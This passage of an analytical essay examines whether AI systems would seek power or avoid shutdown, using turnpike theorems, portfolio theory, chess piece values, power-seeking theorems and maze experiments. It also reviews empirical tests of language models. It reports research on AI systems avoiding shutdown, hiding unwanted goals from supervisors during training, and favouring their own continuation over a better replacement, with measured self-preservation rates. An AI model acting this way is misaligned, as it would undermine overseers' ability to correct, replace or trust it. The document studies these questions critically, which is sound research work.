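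Radner names two conditions as the most restrictive. The first is that no other direction of growth is as profitable as balanced growth at the prices that go with it. The example would fail this condition if computers could build computers just as fast without power plants, because agents could then grow equally fast with many different mixtures and would have no reason to choose the same one. The second is that preferences over final states are *homogeneous*, which means roughly that the planner's preference between mixtures doesn't change as the totals grow. An agent that needs exactly 500 computers and has no use for more violates this condition. So does the archive keeper, for which one data centre is nearly enough.

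Trélat and Zuazua give a precise bound for another standard class of problems. An agent must steer a system from a starting point $x_0$ to a destination $x_1$ in time $T$. At each moment it pays a cost that grows with the square of the distance between the system's state and a desired state, and also with the effort of steering. Let $\bar{x}$ be the cheapest state in which the system could stay put. If the agent is able to steer the system anywhere, then for long enough journeys the distance from $\bar{x}$ at time $t$ is at most

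$$C\left(\|x_0-\bar{x}\|+\|x_1-\bar{x}\|\right)\left(e^{-\nu t}+e^{-\nu(T-t)}\right)$$

The constants $C$ and $\nu$ don't depend on the starting point, the destination or the length of the journey. If $\nu=0.1$, the last factor is about 1.2 halfway through a journey of length 10, but about 0.013 halfway through one of length 100. The same bound applies to the problem's *costates*, which economists interpret as the shadow prices of the state's components. So agents with different destinations put nearly the same prices on their means in the middle of a long journey.

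The bound removes the influence of the destination but not of the costs along the way. Those costs determine the resting state $\bar{x}$, so agents that want different things *during* the journey may settle on different turnpikes. Trélat and Zuazua also extend the result to more complicated systems, but their general theorem there is local, and questions remain open even for some simple examples they give.

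Impatience also matters. Suppose the agent that wants computers can stop at any time, but each step it waits cuts the value of its final stock by more than half. Since its stock only doubles, it should stop after one step at most. An AI system that expects its operators to shut it down after a single task may be in the same position, however patient it is, because it has no later steps in which to use what it builds.

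### Investors with a distant horizon

Turnpike theorems for investors concern how much risk to take. An investor's *relative risk aversion* is the percentage by which the value of an extra dollar to her falls when her wealth rises by 1%. If this number is the same at every level of wealth, she will accept the same proportional gambles whether rich or poor. *Abstract, Classic, and Explicit Turnpikes* (Guasoni, Kardaras and colleagues, 2011) describes the general finding that, as the investment horizon lengthens, any investor's best portfolio approaches that of an investor whose relative risk aversion is constant.

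An investor has $1 million, must repay $500,000 at the end of her investment, and has constant relative risk aversion over what is left. She should set aside enough safe assets to cover the debt and invest the rest as if she owed nothing. If safe assets earn 3% a year, the longer she has before repayment, the less she needs to set aside.

| Years until repayment | Set aside now | Risky holding, compared with an investor who has no debt |
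|---|---|---|
| 1 | $485,000 | 51% |
| 10 | $370,000 | 63% |
| 50 | $112,000 | 89% |
| 100 | $25,000 | 98% |

The debt is the same size in every row, but its effect on what she should do today almost disappears. According to *Turnpike Property and Convergence Rate for an Investment Model* (2014), this makes investment decisions simple, because the same strategy is nearly optimal at the beginning for a family of utility functions.

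For the theorem to hold, Guasoni and colleagues require that the investors value extra dollars similarly once they are very wealthy, that safe investments keep growing without limit, and that trading is free of friction. The first assumption is about ends. It allows investors to differ in any way at low wealth, on the grounds that they won't stay there. An investor who wants nothing beyond a fixed sum doesn't satisfy it.

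Yamamichi (2025), in *Convergence Rates of Turnpike Theorems for Portfolio Choice in Stochastic Factor Models*, finds that portfolios typically converge exponentially as the horizon lengthens. The speed depends on how quickly the investor's utility approaches its limiting form as she gets richer, and on how quickly today's price of a dollar delivered at the horizon falls. At 3% interest, that price is 74 cents for a ten-year horizon and 5 cents for a hundred-year one. In the example, the indebted investor needed about a century to come within 3% of the debt-free one. Faster growth would shorten this, but ten years is not a long horizon at ordinary interest rates.

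Spending along the way can prevent convergence, as it could in the growth models. *Turnpike Property and Convergence Rate for an Investment and Consumption Model* (2018) considers investors who care about both consumption and final wealth. If their utilities for the two have different forms, the classical turnpike property can fail, however distant the horizon.

Guasoni and colleagues also apply their theorem to a retirement fund whose manager tries to maximise the weighted welfare of all the members. Over a long horizon, the manager tends to act for the least risk-averse members. Suppose two members have relative risk aversions of 1/2 and 2, and value an extra dollar equally when each has one unit of wealth. When each has 100 units, an extra dollar adds a thousand times as much to the first member's utility as to the second's, so the first member dominates the total. Similarly, if an observer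 averages over the goals an agent might have, the average may mostly describe the least risk-averse of the possible agents when the horizon is long enough.

### How much risk to take

The investors' portfolios converge to those of investors with constant relative risk aversion, but these differ from one another. The economist Robert Merton worked out how in 1969. In the simplest case, an investor can hold one safe asset and one risky one, and market conditions never change. If the risky asset's expected return exceeds the safe one by $\mu-r$, its volatility is $\sigma$, and the investor's relative risk aversion is $k$, then the best share of wealth to put in the risky asset is

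$$\frac{\mu-r}{k\,\sigma^2}$$

If the excess return is 5% and the volatility is 20%, the variance $\sigma^2$ is 0.04 and the share is 1.25 divided by $k$. An investor with a relative risk aversion of 1 should put 125% of her wealth in the risky asset, borrowing the extra 25%. One with a relative risk aversion of 5 should put in 25%. The horizon doesn't appear in the formula, so a longer one would not bring the two investors' shares closer together.

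Suppose each investor is offered an even chance of doubling her wealth or losing part of it. The bolder investor would accept if she could lose no more than half her wealth, while the more cautious one would refuse if she could lose more than about 15%.

The cautious investor would do badly with the other investor's portfolio, which holds 125% in the risky asset. For her, it is as bad as keeping everything in a safe asset that pays 9.4 percentage points a year less than the real one. Her own best portfolio is as good as a safe asset that pays 0.6 points more. But both investors would rather put any share up to 50% in the risky asset than put in nothing, and they disagree only about larger shares.

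They may also agree on *which* risks to take. Yamamichi gives a formula for the case with several risky assets. When market conditions stay constant, the investor's utility affects only the total amount she puts into them, and the mixture is the same for everyone. If the best mixture is 60% shares in chip makers and 40% shares in energy companies, the bolder investor should hold 75% and 50% of her wealth in them, and the cautious one 15% and 10%. An observer who knew nothing about their ends could predict the ratio of three to two. (When conditions change over time, the investors may also want to protect themselves against those changes, and then the mixture can depend on their utilities too.)

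This helps explain why the theorem prover and the archive keeper disagreed about whether to risk shutdown for nine more data centres. The theorem prover was not risk-averse about data centres because it valued each one equally, while the archive keeper gained little from any after the first. They would have disagreed even if they had agreed on the market value of a data centre.

### What a knight is worth

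Chess players use a shared scale of values when they exchange pieces. Beginners learn that a knight or a bishop is worth three pawns, a rook five and a queen nine. These values work because every player has the same end, to win or at least draw, and the rules stay the same from one game to the next.

Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, estimated how such values depend on the rules. They trained separate versions of AlphaZero, a DeepMind system that learns a game by playing against itself, on classical chess and nine variants. Each version then played 10,000 fast games against itself. From these games they fitted a simple formula that predicts the result from the difference in how many of each piece the two sides have. The formula's weights give the values below, in pawns.

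| Rules | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical chess | 3.05 | 3.33 | 5.63 | 9.50 |
| Stalemate counts as a win | 2.95 | 3.13 | 4.76 | 8.96 |
| Pawns can advance two squares from anywhere | 2.25 | 2.46 | 3.58 | 7.12 |
| Pawns can also move sideways | 1.80 | 1.98 | 2.99 | 5.92 |

Suppose a player can give up a rook for a bishop and two pawns. By these estimates, she would lose 0.3 pawns in classical chess, but gain 0.37 if stalemate counted as a win, 0.88 if pawns could advance two squares from anywhere, and 0.99 if they could move sideways. Counting stalemate as a win changes only the value of one kind of ending, not how the pieces move, and that is enough to turn the estimated loss into a gain. The margins are small, though, and the beginner's values make the trade an even exchange.

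Tomašev and colleagues say that these numbers aren't a gold standard, because a piece's value also depends on the position and the stage of the game. AlphaZero chooses moves using a neural network that estimates the expected result from the whole position, rather than by counting pieces. This estimate is a value function for the goal of winning, and the piece values roughly summarize how it varies with material. Strong players also give up material for a direct attack on the king.

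One of the variants allows players to capture their own pieces. AlphaZero did this in about half of the games. It usually captured a pawn, but 1% of these captures took its own queen. Tomašev and colleagues report that most of the queen captures were unnecessary and came in positions that AlphaZero was already winning. Its training didn't reward winning quickly, so a queen it didn't need was worth nothing to it. Someone who expected it to protect its most powerful piece because a queen is useful for almost anything would have been wrong in those games.

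In losing chess, players must capture whenever they can, and the aim is to lose all of one's own pieces. A queen can then be a liability, because an opponent can force it to capture one piece after another. The queen has as many moves as in ordinary chess, but a player who relies on the usual piece values may keep a piece she should be trying to lose.

Piece values therefore let us compare many situations for one end, while market prices let us compare plans that serve many ends. An observer could make a similar price list for AI systems that share a task and an environment by recording which trade-offs were associated with success. The observer would need to recheck the list whenever the task or the environment changed.

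### A checklist for a real conflict

Before using a common currency to predict how an agent will resolve a conflict between subgoals, an observer can ask the following questions.

- Does one option allow everything the other does, and more? If so, no exchange rate is needed, unless the extra options have costs or change how others behave.
- Can the agent exchange what the options yield, at prices that its own trades hardly move? If so, compare their market values, and check how large the trading costs would have to be to reverse the ranking.
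- Could the agent lose something that it can't buy back, such as its existence or its present goals? Market values leave that loss out, so the observer has to estimate how much it matters to this agent.
- Can the agent reinvest its gains for many steps before it needs the final product? If so, its early choices may depend very little on what that product is. Count how many times its resources could double rather than how many years it has.
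- Does it care about what happens along the way, or will it reach a point where it has enough? Either can give it a different plan from the start.
- Do the options differ much in risk? If so, work out the range of risk aversion over which the prediction holds, and look for evidence about where the agent falls.
- Did the prices come from agents with the same end, acting under the same rules? If not, estimate them again.

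The theorem prover choosing between backup copies and computers can use market prices to find the cheapest way to get a given amount of protection or computing. A long horizon gives it reason to reinvest, and so to give whatever it builds some protection. But to predict how many copies it will buy, the observer still has to know how much the system would lose if it were destroyed.

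## From all possible goals to the goals that training produces

The usual values of chess pieces help predict how a player will trade them because we know the player wants to win. We may not know what a trained AI system wants, and a measure such as POWER deals with this by averaging over the goals it might have. But the goals that training produces aren't a random sample of possible goals, and a system may not reliably act on the goal it has learned.

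Suppose we want to forecast whether a system will avoid being shut down. Let $g$ be the probability that training gives it a goal that favours avoiding shutdown, and let $q$ be the probability that it acts on its goal in this situation. If it doesn't, it may still avoid shutdown out of habit or by accident, with probability $h$. If none of these depends on the others, the overall probability is

$$qg+(1-q)h$$

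With $q=0.6$, $g=0.9$ and $h=0.1$, the forecast is 58%. If training tends to produce goals that lead the agent to accept shutdown, so that $g$ is only 0.3, the forecast falls to 22%. The theorems about POWER are relevant only to $g$, and they support a high value only if training produces goals in roughly the proportions in which the theorems count them. They give no estimate of $g$ for pairs of options they don't rank.

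### From useful to pursued

The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes three claims about convergent means such as power:

- *Goal Realization*: these means would make an agent more likely to achieve its goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
- *Goal Pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue them.
- *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*: many agents would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

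Bostrom's definition moves directly from the first claim to the second. Thorstad objects that agents have more than one goal. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Money has a positive shadow price for him, but the robbery would still set back his goals more than it advanced them.

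The third claim also raises the question of how far an agent will go. Suppose an agent gets $\sqrt{B}$ units of utility from $B$ units of resources, all of which it must take from other people, and that it counts each unit taken as a loss of $c$. It does best by taking $B=1/(4c^2)$ units. An agent with $c=0.05$ takes 100 units, and one with $c=0.005$ takes 10,000. Both pursue resources, so Thorstad is right that we can't tell how far an agent will go just from the fact that it pursues them. But the second agent still cares about what other people lose, a tenth as much as the first does, and it takes a hundred times as much from them.

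Much therefore depends on how badly training could get these weights wrong. Thorstad accepts that designers sometimes reward the wrong thing. In one case he cites, an agent rewarded when few unwatered tomatoes were visible put a bucket over its head. He also accepts that a system can learn a goal that fits its training but not new situations, and that developers may fail to notice. But he argues that no known example involves an error nearly large enough to cause catastrophe, and that many involve very simple systems.

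He expects language models to do better because they understand so much about human morality. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up research if it were a superintelligence told only to cure cancer as fast as possible. It said it would not, and gave moral reasons. This is fair evidence that the model understands the objection, but much weaker evidence of what a system would do with real tools and a task to finish, since a system can describe a consideration correctly and still give it little weight.

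### What most permutations favour

Suppose an agent values shutdown above every other state. By Turner and colleagues' count, most ways of shuffling its rewards would make it prefer to stay on, but, as Thorstad writes, "this agent maximizes her values and not involutions thereof". (An involution is a shuffle made up of swaps.)

Thorstad thinks the count is best read as a claim about luck. If slightly different training could easily have given the agent any of the shuffled goals, we should expect many agents trained in similar ways to avoid shutdown. But he doubts that the agent could so easily have ended up with those goals. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, and he doesn't think a slightly different upbringing could easily have reversed those values.

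We can put this disagreement in numbers. Suppose there are $n$ lasting outcomes besides shutdown, and that a system's goal picks out one outcome as best. Let $k$ be how many times likelier training is to produce the goal that favours shutdown than any one of the others. The probability that the system prefers to avoid shutdown is then

$$\frac{n}{n+k}$$

With two other outcomes and $k=1$, this is two-thirds, the same as we get by counting permutations. With a thousand other outcomes it is 99.9%, and training has to favour the shutdown goal by a factor of a thousand to bring it down to a half. The best argument for taking the count seriously is that, with so many other outcomes, modest care by the designers wouldn't be enough.

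Thorstad answers that $k$ can grow along with $n$. He could also blackmail or murder the old lady, and listing these options adds harmful outcomes without making him more likely to choose one. Someone who has learned not to harm strangers didn't learn it separately for each crime. The count is therefore most informative if training shapes a system's values one outcome at a time, and it becomes less informative as training shapes them in larger groups.

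He makes a similar point with a thought experiment called Dreamland, which replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of states that an agent can move around in but never leave, each as harmless as counting sheep. If there are nine such states and three lasting outcomes outside, all with independent random rewards, a patient agent will prefer a state in Dreamland 75% of the time, although it would have chosen a single shutdown state only 25% of the time. If we believe this result, we can make AI systems safe by telling them about Dreamland. If we instead think that a sophisticated system would see little difference between nine ways of counting sheep, then we can infer little about its attitude to shutdown from the number of states either.

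A defender of the theorems can accept the second answer and count only the outcomes that the system's goals distinguish. If the system cares about events outside its computer, Dreamland and shutdown are about equally useless to it, and most goals of that kind favour avoiding both. This reply is reasonable, but it relies on a claim about what the system cares about, which the theorems cannot supply.

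Thorstad also objects that a tendency to avoid shutdown isn't the same as a tendency to take resources from people. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that the first extends to the second. An agent with more POWER is better placed to achieve its goals, but those goals might be to benefit humanity or save the whales. If a system's goals had gone wrong, its operators would want to correct it, so they would still worry if it avoided shutdown. How much harm it did would depend on its goals.

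Thorstad makes an earlier version of the argument in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), objecting that the theorems assume almost nothing about the people who design AI systems. We want to know what will happen given the choices designers actually make. A result about what would happen if designers used no judgement shows at most that they should use some judgement.

### Procedures that can be pointed at many goals

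*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption that the agent chooses optimally. It considers any procedure that takes a setting, such as a reward function, as input and produces a choice. The procedure is *retargetable* from one set of outcomes to another if a single rearrangement turns every setting that favours the first set into one that favours the second.

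Their simplest example is a Pac-Man player who can die at once or survive and then eat either a cherry or an apple. The table compares four procedures for choosing among the three outcomes.

| Procedure | Settings that favour survival | Retargetable from death to fruit? |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the outcome with the highest utility | 4 of the 6 ways to assign three different utilities | Yes |
| Choose one of the three outcomes at random | All, with a 2/3 chance of surviving | Yes |
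| Read a number from 1 to 6, and die only if it is 1 | 5 of 6 | Yes |
| Always die | None | No |

If $n$ different rearrangements can each redirect the procedure, and they never lead to the same setting twice, then within every family of settings that are rearrangements of one another, at least $n$ times as many settings favour the second set as favour the first. Turner and Tadepalli compare moving down with four other opening actions in the adventure game Montezuma's Revenge. An agent that takes the action with the highest immediate reward can be redirected in four ways, by swapping the reward for moving down with that of each alternative. At least four times as many reward functions therefore favour one of the alternatives as favour moving down.

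The result is useful because it covers systems that are far from optimal. To apply it to a trained system, we treat the whole training process as the procedure and the reward function as its setting. Turner and Tadepalli argue that more powerful training methods will be more retargetable, because people want systems they can direct to many tasks. They describe the further claim that such systems will take power from humanity as speculation.

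But retargetability doesn't show which setting people will choose. Most positions of a steering wheel would take a car off a bend in the road, and we can't work out from this how often drivers crash. We can limit the theorem to plausible settings, but someone then has to check that these still include the rearranged settings it needs.

The random procedure in the table shows another limit. It survives two times out of three only because two of the three outcomes involve surviving. It has no preference for surviving and would give up nothing to do so, whereas the agent that maximises utility might give up a great deal. Turner and Tadepalli's theorem gives both a tendency to "seek power", so we can't infer from it either one's exchange rate between survival and anything else.

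### Goals that fit the training

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, try to narrow down the possible goals. They assume that a system learns a goal during training, meaning internal representations of the outcomes it favours and disfavours. The *training-compatible goal set* consists of the goals consistent with the rewards the system received. They illustrate this with CoinRun, a game in which the player runs through a level to reach a coin. If the coin is always at the far end during training, a system that wants the coin and a system that wants to reach the end will earn the same rewards, so both goals are in the set.

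Krakovna and Kramar then put the system in a new situation where it can shut down or avoid shutting down. They assume that each goal in the set is equally likely. They prove that such a system can be retargeted away from shutdown without changing its rewards on the training data, so Turner and Tadepalli's theorem applies to the goals that training leaves open. They conclude that the system is likely to avoid shutdown.

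How likely a system is to prefer shutdown depends on which outcomes its training covered. Suppose a patient system must settle in one of four outcomes, one of which is shutdown, and all four are new to it. If their rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, it prefers shutdown with probability 1/4. Now suppose that training included shutdown and taught the system to value it at 0.9. The system then prefers shutdown unless one of the three new outcomes is worth more, so the probability rises to $0.9^3$, or about 73%. With ten new outcomes, it is about 35%. Swapping the value of shutdown with that of a new outcome would now contradict the training data, so this way of retargeting the system is no longer available.

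The assumption that all compatible goals are equally likely is harder to defend. Two goals can fit the training equally well even if a neural network learns one far more readily, perhaps because it is simpler. Suppose eight compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown and a ninth favours accepting it. If all nine are equally likely, there is an 89% chance that the system prefers to avoid shutdown. If training is 16 times as likely to produce the ninth goal as any of the others, the chance is 33%. Krakovna and Kramar's result narrows the question from all possible goals to those compatible with training, but we still need to know how likely training is to produce each one.

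More training doesn't always help to separate systems with unwanted goals from the rest. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a system that has broad, unwanted goals and expects its supervisors to penalise bad behaviour. Such a system would behave as they prefer during training, and the high reward it earned would reinforce the goals that led it to do so. If one in ten candidate systems had such goals and all ten behaved perfectly, the chance that any given one had them would still be one in ten after we watched their behaviour. This is probably the best reply to Thorstad's confidence in well-chosen training environments, but it assumes that the system acquired such goals early and understands its situation well enough to hide them.

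Thorstad concludes that the case for power-seeking needs more substantial assumptions about the agents in question, including how they learn and how people train them. Tarsney points out that results that depend on substantial assumptions about an agent's final goals or its environment give only limited support to the claim that power is a convergent goal in Bostrom's sense. However, someone forecasting the behaviour of one system doesn't need power to be useful for nearly every goal, and can rely on a narrow assumption as long as it's true of that system.

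### Rewards, habits and Turner's second thoughts

Even if we knew which reward function the developers used, we wouldn't know whether the system was trying to maximise it. Turner argued in 2022 that capable training methods needn't produce networks that are best understood as optimising their reward. Turner and Tadepalli summarise the argument in a footnote, writing that reward "provides gradients to the network". This means that reward determines how training adjusts the network, but it doesn't ensure that the resulting system will pursue reward in situations unlike those in training.

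For example, developers might reward a system for each theorem it proves, and it might learn a set of good habits for writing proofs. If offered more computers, an optimal agent with the same reward function would work out how many more theorems they would yield, but the trained system might ignore the offer and carry on with its proof. In that case $q$ is close to zero, and what happens depends on $h$, which the theorems do not cover.

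Turner later went further and said that a critic had been right to think the study of optimal policies misguided. He had defended it against that critic in an online discussion of his early results, and he now called his failure to listen a serious error that had made his work much less useful. He still thought the theorems showed something interesting about utility functions that a system might use in its own planning, but not about the best policies for the reward function used to train it.

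Thorstad raises a related worry that he calls the wise fool problem. He argues that writers credit future AI systems with enough planning ability to overpower humanity, but represent them with simple reinforcement learning models that seem to leave no room for reflecting on whether to do so. A defender can reply that a reward function may assign a very low value to any state in which people are harmed. The model can therefore represent a considerate agent as easily as a ruthless one, but it doesn't explain which one training will produce.

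Turner's original defence still has some force. A weak chess player can't predict a champion's opening moves but can be confident that the champion won't fall for a checkmate in two. Similarly, a system that plans for some goal needn't be near optimal to notice that it will fail if someone switches it off tomorrow. This argument supports predictions about choices where one option is much better for the system than the other. It helps less with close trade-offs, just as the weak player can't predict whether the champion will give up a rook for a bishop and two pawns.

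### POWER in a maze

POWER can also fail to rank the options of a system that does plan well for a goal. Suppose a chatbot has two possible replies at each turn, and our model of its situation records the whole conversation. After ten turns there are 1,024 possible conversations, and half of them follow each first reply. If every conversation has its own random reward, the two first replies lead to equal POWER, whatever their content. POWER differs between replies only if one of them closes off later choices, for instance by ending the conversation.

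In a maze, by contrast, an agent can reach everywhere else more easily from some positions than from others. In a series of posts that includes *Instrumental convergence: scale and physical interactions* (2022), Edouard Harris and Simon Suo calculated POWER for agents in several small mazes and grids. They used uniform random rewards, as in the examples with the dead end and the junction.

For a single agent with a discount factor of 0.01, which cares about little beyond its next step, POWER was highest at junctions, lower in corridors and lowest at dead ends. All the junctions scored about the same. For a far-sighted agent, with a discount factor of 0.99, POWER was concentrated in a few central cells. Harris and Suo compare two junctions with equally many exits. The agent can reach any cell in the maze within 7 steps from the more central junction, but some cells are at least 10 steps away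 from the other. The far-sighted agent has more POWER at the central junction.

Harris and Suo then add a second agent. One agent stands for a human and the other for a powerful AI that learns much faster. The human first learns the best plan for each of its possible goals while the AI moves at random. They then freeze the human's plans and let the AI learn the best response to them. With the human still following its old plan, they calculate how much each agent can expect to achieve from every pair of positions. The maze has 31 cells, so there are 961 pairs if the agents can share a cell and 930 if they can't.

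The two agents' goals were statistically unrelated, but the correlation between their POWERs across all the pairs of positions was negative in every case. Positions that were good for one agent therefore tended to be bad for the other.

| Discount factor | Agents can share a cell | Agents can't share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| 0.99 | −0.32 | −0.45 |

Forbidding the agents to share a cell made short-sighted agents' interests less opposed and far-sighted agents' interests more opposed. Short-sighted agents both lose options when they stand side by side, so both do better apart. A far-sighted AI, however, can use its body to trap the human in a dead-end corridor. Harris and Suo were surprised by how abruptly this effect appeared in the AI's POWER as they raised the discount factor above about 0.9.

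The rule about sharing cells can also reverse the ranking of two positions. Harris and Suo keep the human in one place and put the AI either next to it in a corridor or at a junction further off. With a discount factor of 0.1, if the agents can share a cell, the human's POWER is 0.680 when the AI is next to it and 0.653 when the AI is at the junction. If they can't share a cell, the values are 0.640 and 0.651.

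On a smaller grid of nine cells, where the agents could share a cell, the correlation between the agents' POWERs was about −0.5 when their goals were unrelated and 1 when their goals were identical. Harris and Suo also gave the agents identical goals some of the time and unrelated goals otherwise. The correlation between the agents' goals had to reach about 0.2 before the correlation between their POWERs rose to zero. They take this as a sign that developers have to actively work to avoid conflict, although they note that the shape of the curve depends on how they mixed the goals.

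The agents can walk through each other, but their goals still put them in conflict. Harris and Suo gave each agent a separate random reward for every *pair* of positions, so whenever the AI takes a step, the human faces a completely new set of rewards. If each agent's rewards had depended only on its own position, its POWER would have too, and the correlation over all 961 pairs would have been exactly zero. The correlations of −0.54 and −0.32 therefore depend on a goal distribution in which each agent's rewards vary greatly and randomly with the other's position.

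The human in these experiments also never adapts to the AI, which makes it easier to exploit than a real person. Harris and Suo say their conclusions rest on anecdotal examples rather than a systematic investigation. Since they computed the best plan for each random goal, the experiments show what would be valuable in a maze to an agent with such a goal, but not which goals a training process would instil.

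The trap in the corridor also shows that we can infer little about an agent's next move from a high POWER score. The AI's POWER was highest when the human was in the dead end and the AI was still two steps away from being able to block it. To trap the human, the AI would have to stand at the mouth of the corridor and give up some of its own freedom of movement. Whether it should do so depends on which of its possible goals it actually has.

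## What tests of language-model agents show about their trade-offs

Harris and Suo calculated what would be valuable in a maze to an agent with a random goal. With language models, researchers can observe what a trained system chooses, then change its goal or instructions and see whether its choices change. A system that wants survival and access only as means should stop seeking them when they no longer help with its task, while one with a general desire for power should continue.

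### Utilities fitted to forced choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, drew pairs from a set of 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 language models which of the two they would prefer. The models had to answer A or B. The researchers asked each question in both orders, because a model may favour whichever option comes first. They then fitted a utility function with some noise in it. Each outcome has an average utility $u$ and a variance $v$. To predict a choice between $x$ and $y$, we divide the gap between their averages by the noise in the comparison:

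$$z=\frac{u_x-u_y}{\sqrt{v_x+v_y}}$$

The chance that the model picks $x$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$. If the average for $x$ is higher by 1 and both variances are 0.5, then $z=1$ and the model should pick $x$ 84% of the time.

The fit improved with model size. For the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen triples of outcomes formed a cycle. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, these models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

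To find exchange rates, Mazeika and colleagues asked about different quantities $N$ of each good $X$ and fitted the curve

$$U_X(N)=a_X\ln N+b_X$$

By this method, GPT-4o would give up roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. These rates can depend on the quantities. If two goods have the same $b$ but $a$ is 1 for the first and 2 for the second, a single unit of each is worth the same, but ten units of the second are worth a hundred of the first.

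The researchers also tested whether models value a means for what it leads to. They wrote 20 scenarios, each with two starting situations and two final outcomes. Suppose one starting situation leads to the good outcome 70% of the time and the other 20% of the time. If the good outcome is worth 1 and the bad one 0, the starting situations should be worth 0.7 and 0.2. Larger models came closer to this pattern, and it disappeared when the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities. We would expect this if the models value a means by its likely results, at least when they answer questions about it.

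### A score for power, set against the utilities

Mazeika and colleagues then scored each outcome for how much personal power it would give an AI, and correlated these scores with the models' utilities. The correlation was moderately high for non-coercive power, and it didn't rise or fall with model size. For coercive power, which relies on physical force, larger models tended towards a strong negative correlation, although some capable models still had a high positive one.

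Knowing how much power an outcome confers helps to predict these models' stated preferences, but whether more power makes the outcome more or less preferred depends on the kind of power. A measure that only counts what an AI could do would miss that difference. A correlation across 500 assorted outcomes also doesn't show how much of one thing a model would give up for another. Models might prefer legal rights and money to a parrot, which would produce a positive correlation, but we still wouldn't know how many computers they would give up for a backup copy.

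Two of the other results concern assumptions that a power measure needs. Offered $1,000 now or another sum up to 60 months later, GPT-4o discounted the future *hyperbolically*, valuing a payment $n$ months away at a fraction $1/(1+kn)$ of its face value. If $k$ is 0.1, delaying a payment from now to next month reduces its value by 9%, but delaying it from month 59 to month 60 reduces it by only 1.4%. No single discount factor $\gamma$ can reproduce both. Larger models were also more averse to futures in which their strong preferences had reversed. POWER can't capture this aversion because it doesn't depend on the agent's present goals. Mazeika and colleagues add that this result doesn't show that present models actively resist such changes.

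### Stable answers that change nothing else

Critics have questioned whether one utility function describes these systems. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which models answered less consistently when experimenters reversed the order of the options or negated a statement. Averaging over both orders cancels a bias towards one position but can also hide it, because a model that always answers A will appear exactly indifferent between every pair of outcomes.

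*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) argues that the inconsistencies have a structure and aren't just noise around a single ranking. Suppose a model usually picks X over Y, and Y over Z. If its choices came from a single ranking with equal noise on every outcome, it would pick X over Z at least as often as it picks X over Y or Y over Z. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b violated this condition on a set of moral dilemmas.

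The violation is less damaging to Mazeika and colleagues than it looks, because they allow the utilities of some outcomes to be noisier than others. If X, Y and Z have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0, with a standard deviation of 3 for X and 0.3 for the others, the model picks Y over Z 99% of the time but X over Z only 75% of the time, even though each outcome has a single average utility. But if a model has several rankings, and the question determines which one it uses, an exchange rate fitted to all its answers may not describe any of those rankings.

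Asking for amounts of money is a stricter test. If a person would pay $12 for a mug and $8 for a notebook, she should need $4 to swap the mug for the notebook. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked language models for judgements of this kind and found that no single utility function could faithfully summarise the answers. But the models were estimating what somebody else would pay, so the result is better evidence about their skill at estimating than about their own ends.

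More seriously, the utilities may have little effect outside the questionnaire. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities for seven models, and these predicted 94.4% of the choices held back from the fitting. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. If a model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Judges compared an entry written for a high-ranked outcome with one written for a low-ranked outcome, without knowing which was which.

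| Difference between the two prompts | How often the judges chose the entry in italics |
|---|---|
| *High-ranked* or low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| *Strong appeal for effort* or none | 76.8% |
| *"World-class"* or merely "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| *Harmful outcome* or no outcome at all | 40.5% |

The models could evidently have written better, since urging them to try harder improved their work, but the chance of getting a preferred outcome made no detectable difference. They did respond to some consequences, writing worse when the cause was harmful. Perhaps they didn't believe in the sponsor, but that wouldn't explain this drop in quality. Forecasting whether a system will avoid shutdown requires both the probability $g$ that it has a certain goal and the probability $q$ that it acts on that goal. Pairwise choices are evidence about $g$, and this experiment suggests that $q$ can be close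 to zero even when those choices are very regular.

### Survival against a better replacement

In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) tested a trade-off between survival and performance. They asked 23 models whether an organisation should replace its current AI system with a candidate that scored up to five percentage points higher on average. Each model judged the same 1,000 cases twice, once playing the current system and once playing the candidate. The *self-preservation rate* is the share of cases in which the model recommended keeping the current system when playing that system, but replacing it when playing the candidate.

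The rate ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4, and exceeded 40% for 13 of the models. A model that answered at random would have a rate of 25%, but it would also vote against itself in both roles 25% of the time. Migliarini and colleagues report that this almost never happened, so the assigned role clearly affected the models' votes.

The self-preservation rate fell as the performance gap between the systems widened. We would expect this if a model will sacrifice a point or two of performance to stay in use, but not an unlimited amount. The rate also fell with more reasoning. For gpt-oss-20b, it was 69.8% at the lowest reasoning setting and 37.9% at the highest. If thinking carefully about their goals led models to seek survival, we might have expected more reasoning to raise the rate.

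Describing the successor as a continuation of the model lowered the rate, and describing the two as competitors raised it. An agent that wants its goals to outlast it has a reason to respond this way, but so does a model playing the part its prompt assigns. A model that argues for whatever product it represents would also have a high rate. We could separate the two explanations by asking the model to speak for a system other than itself. If it defended that system just as often, the role would explain its behavior.

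### Telling a model to keep going or to give way

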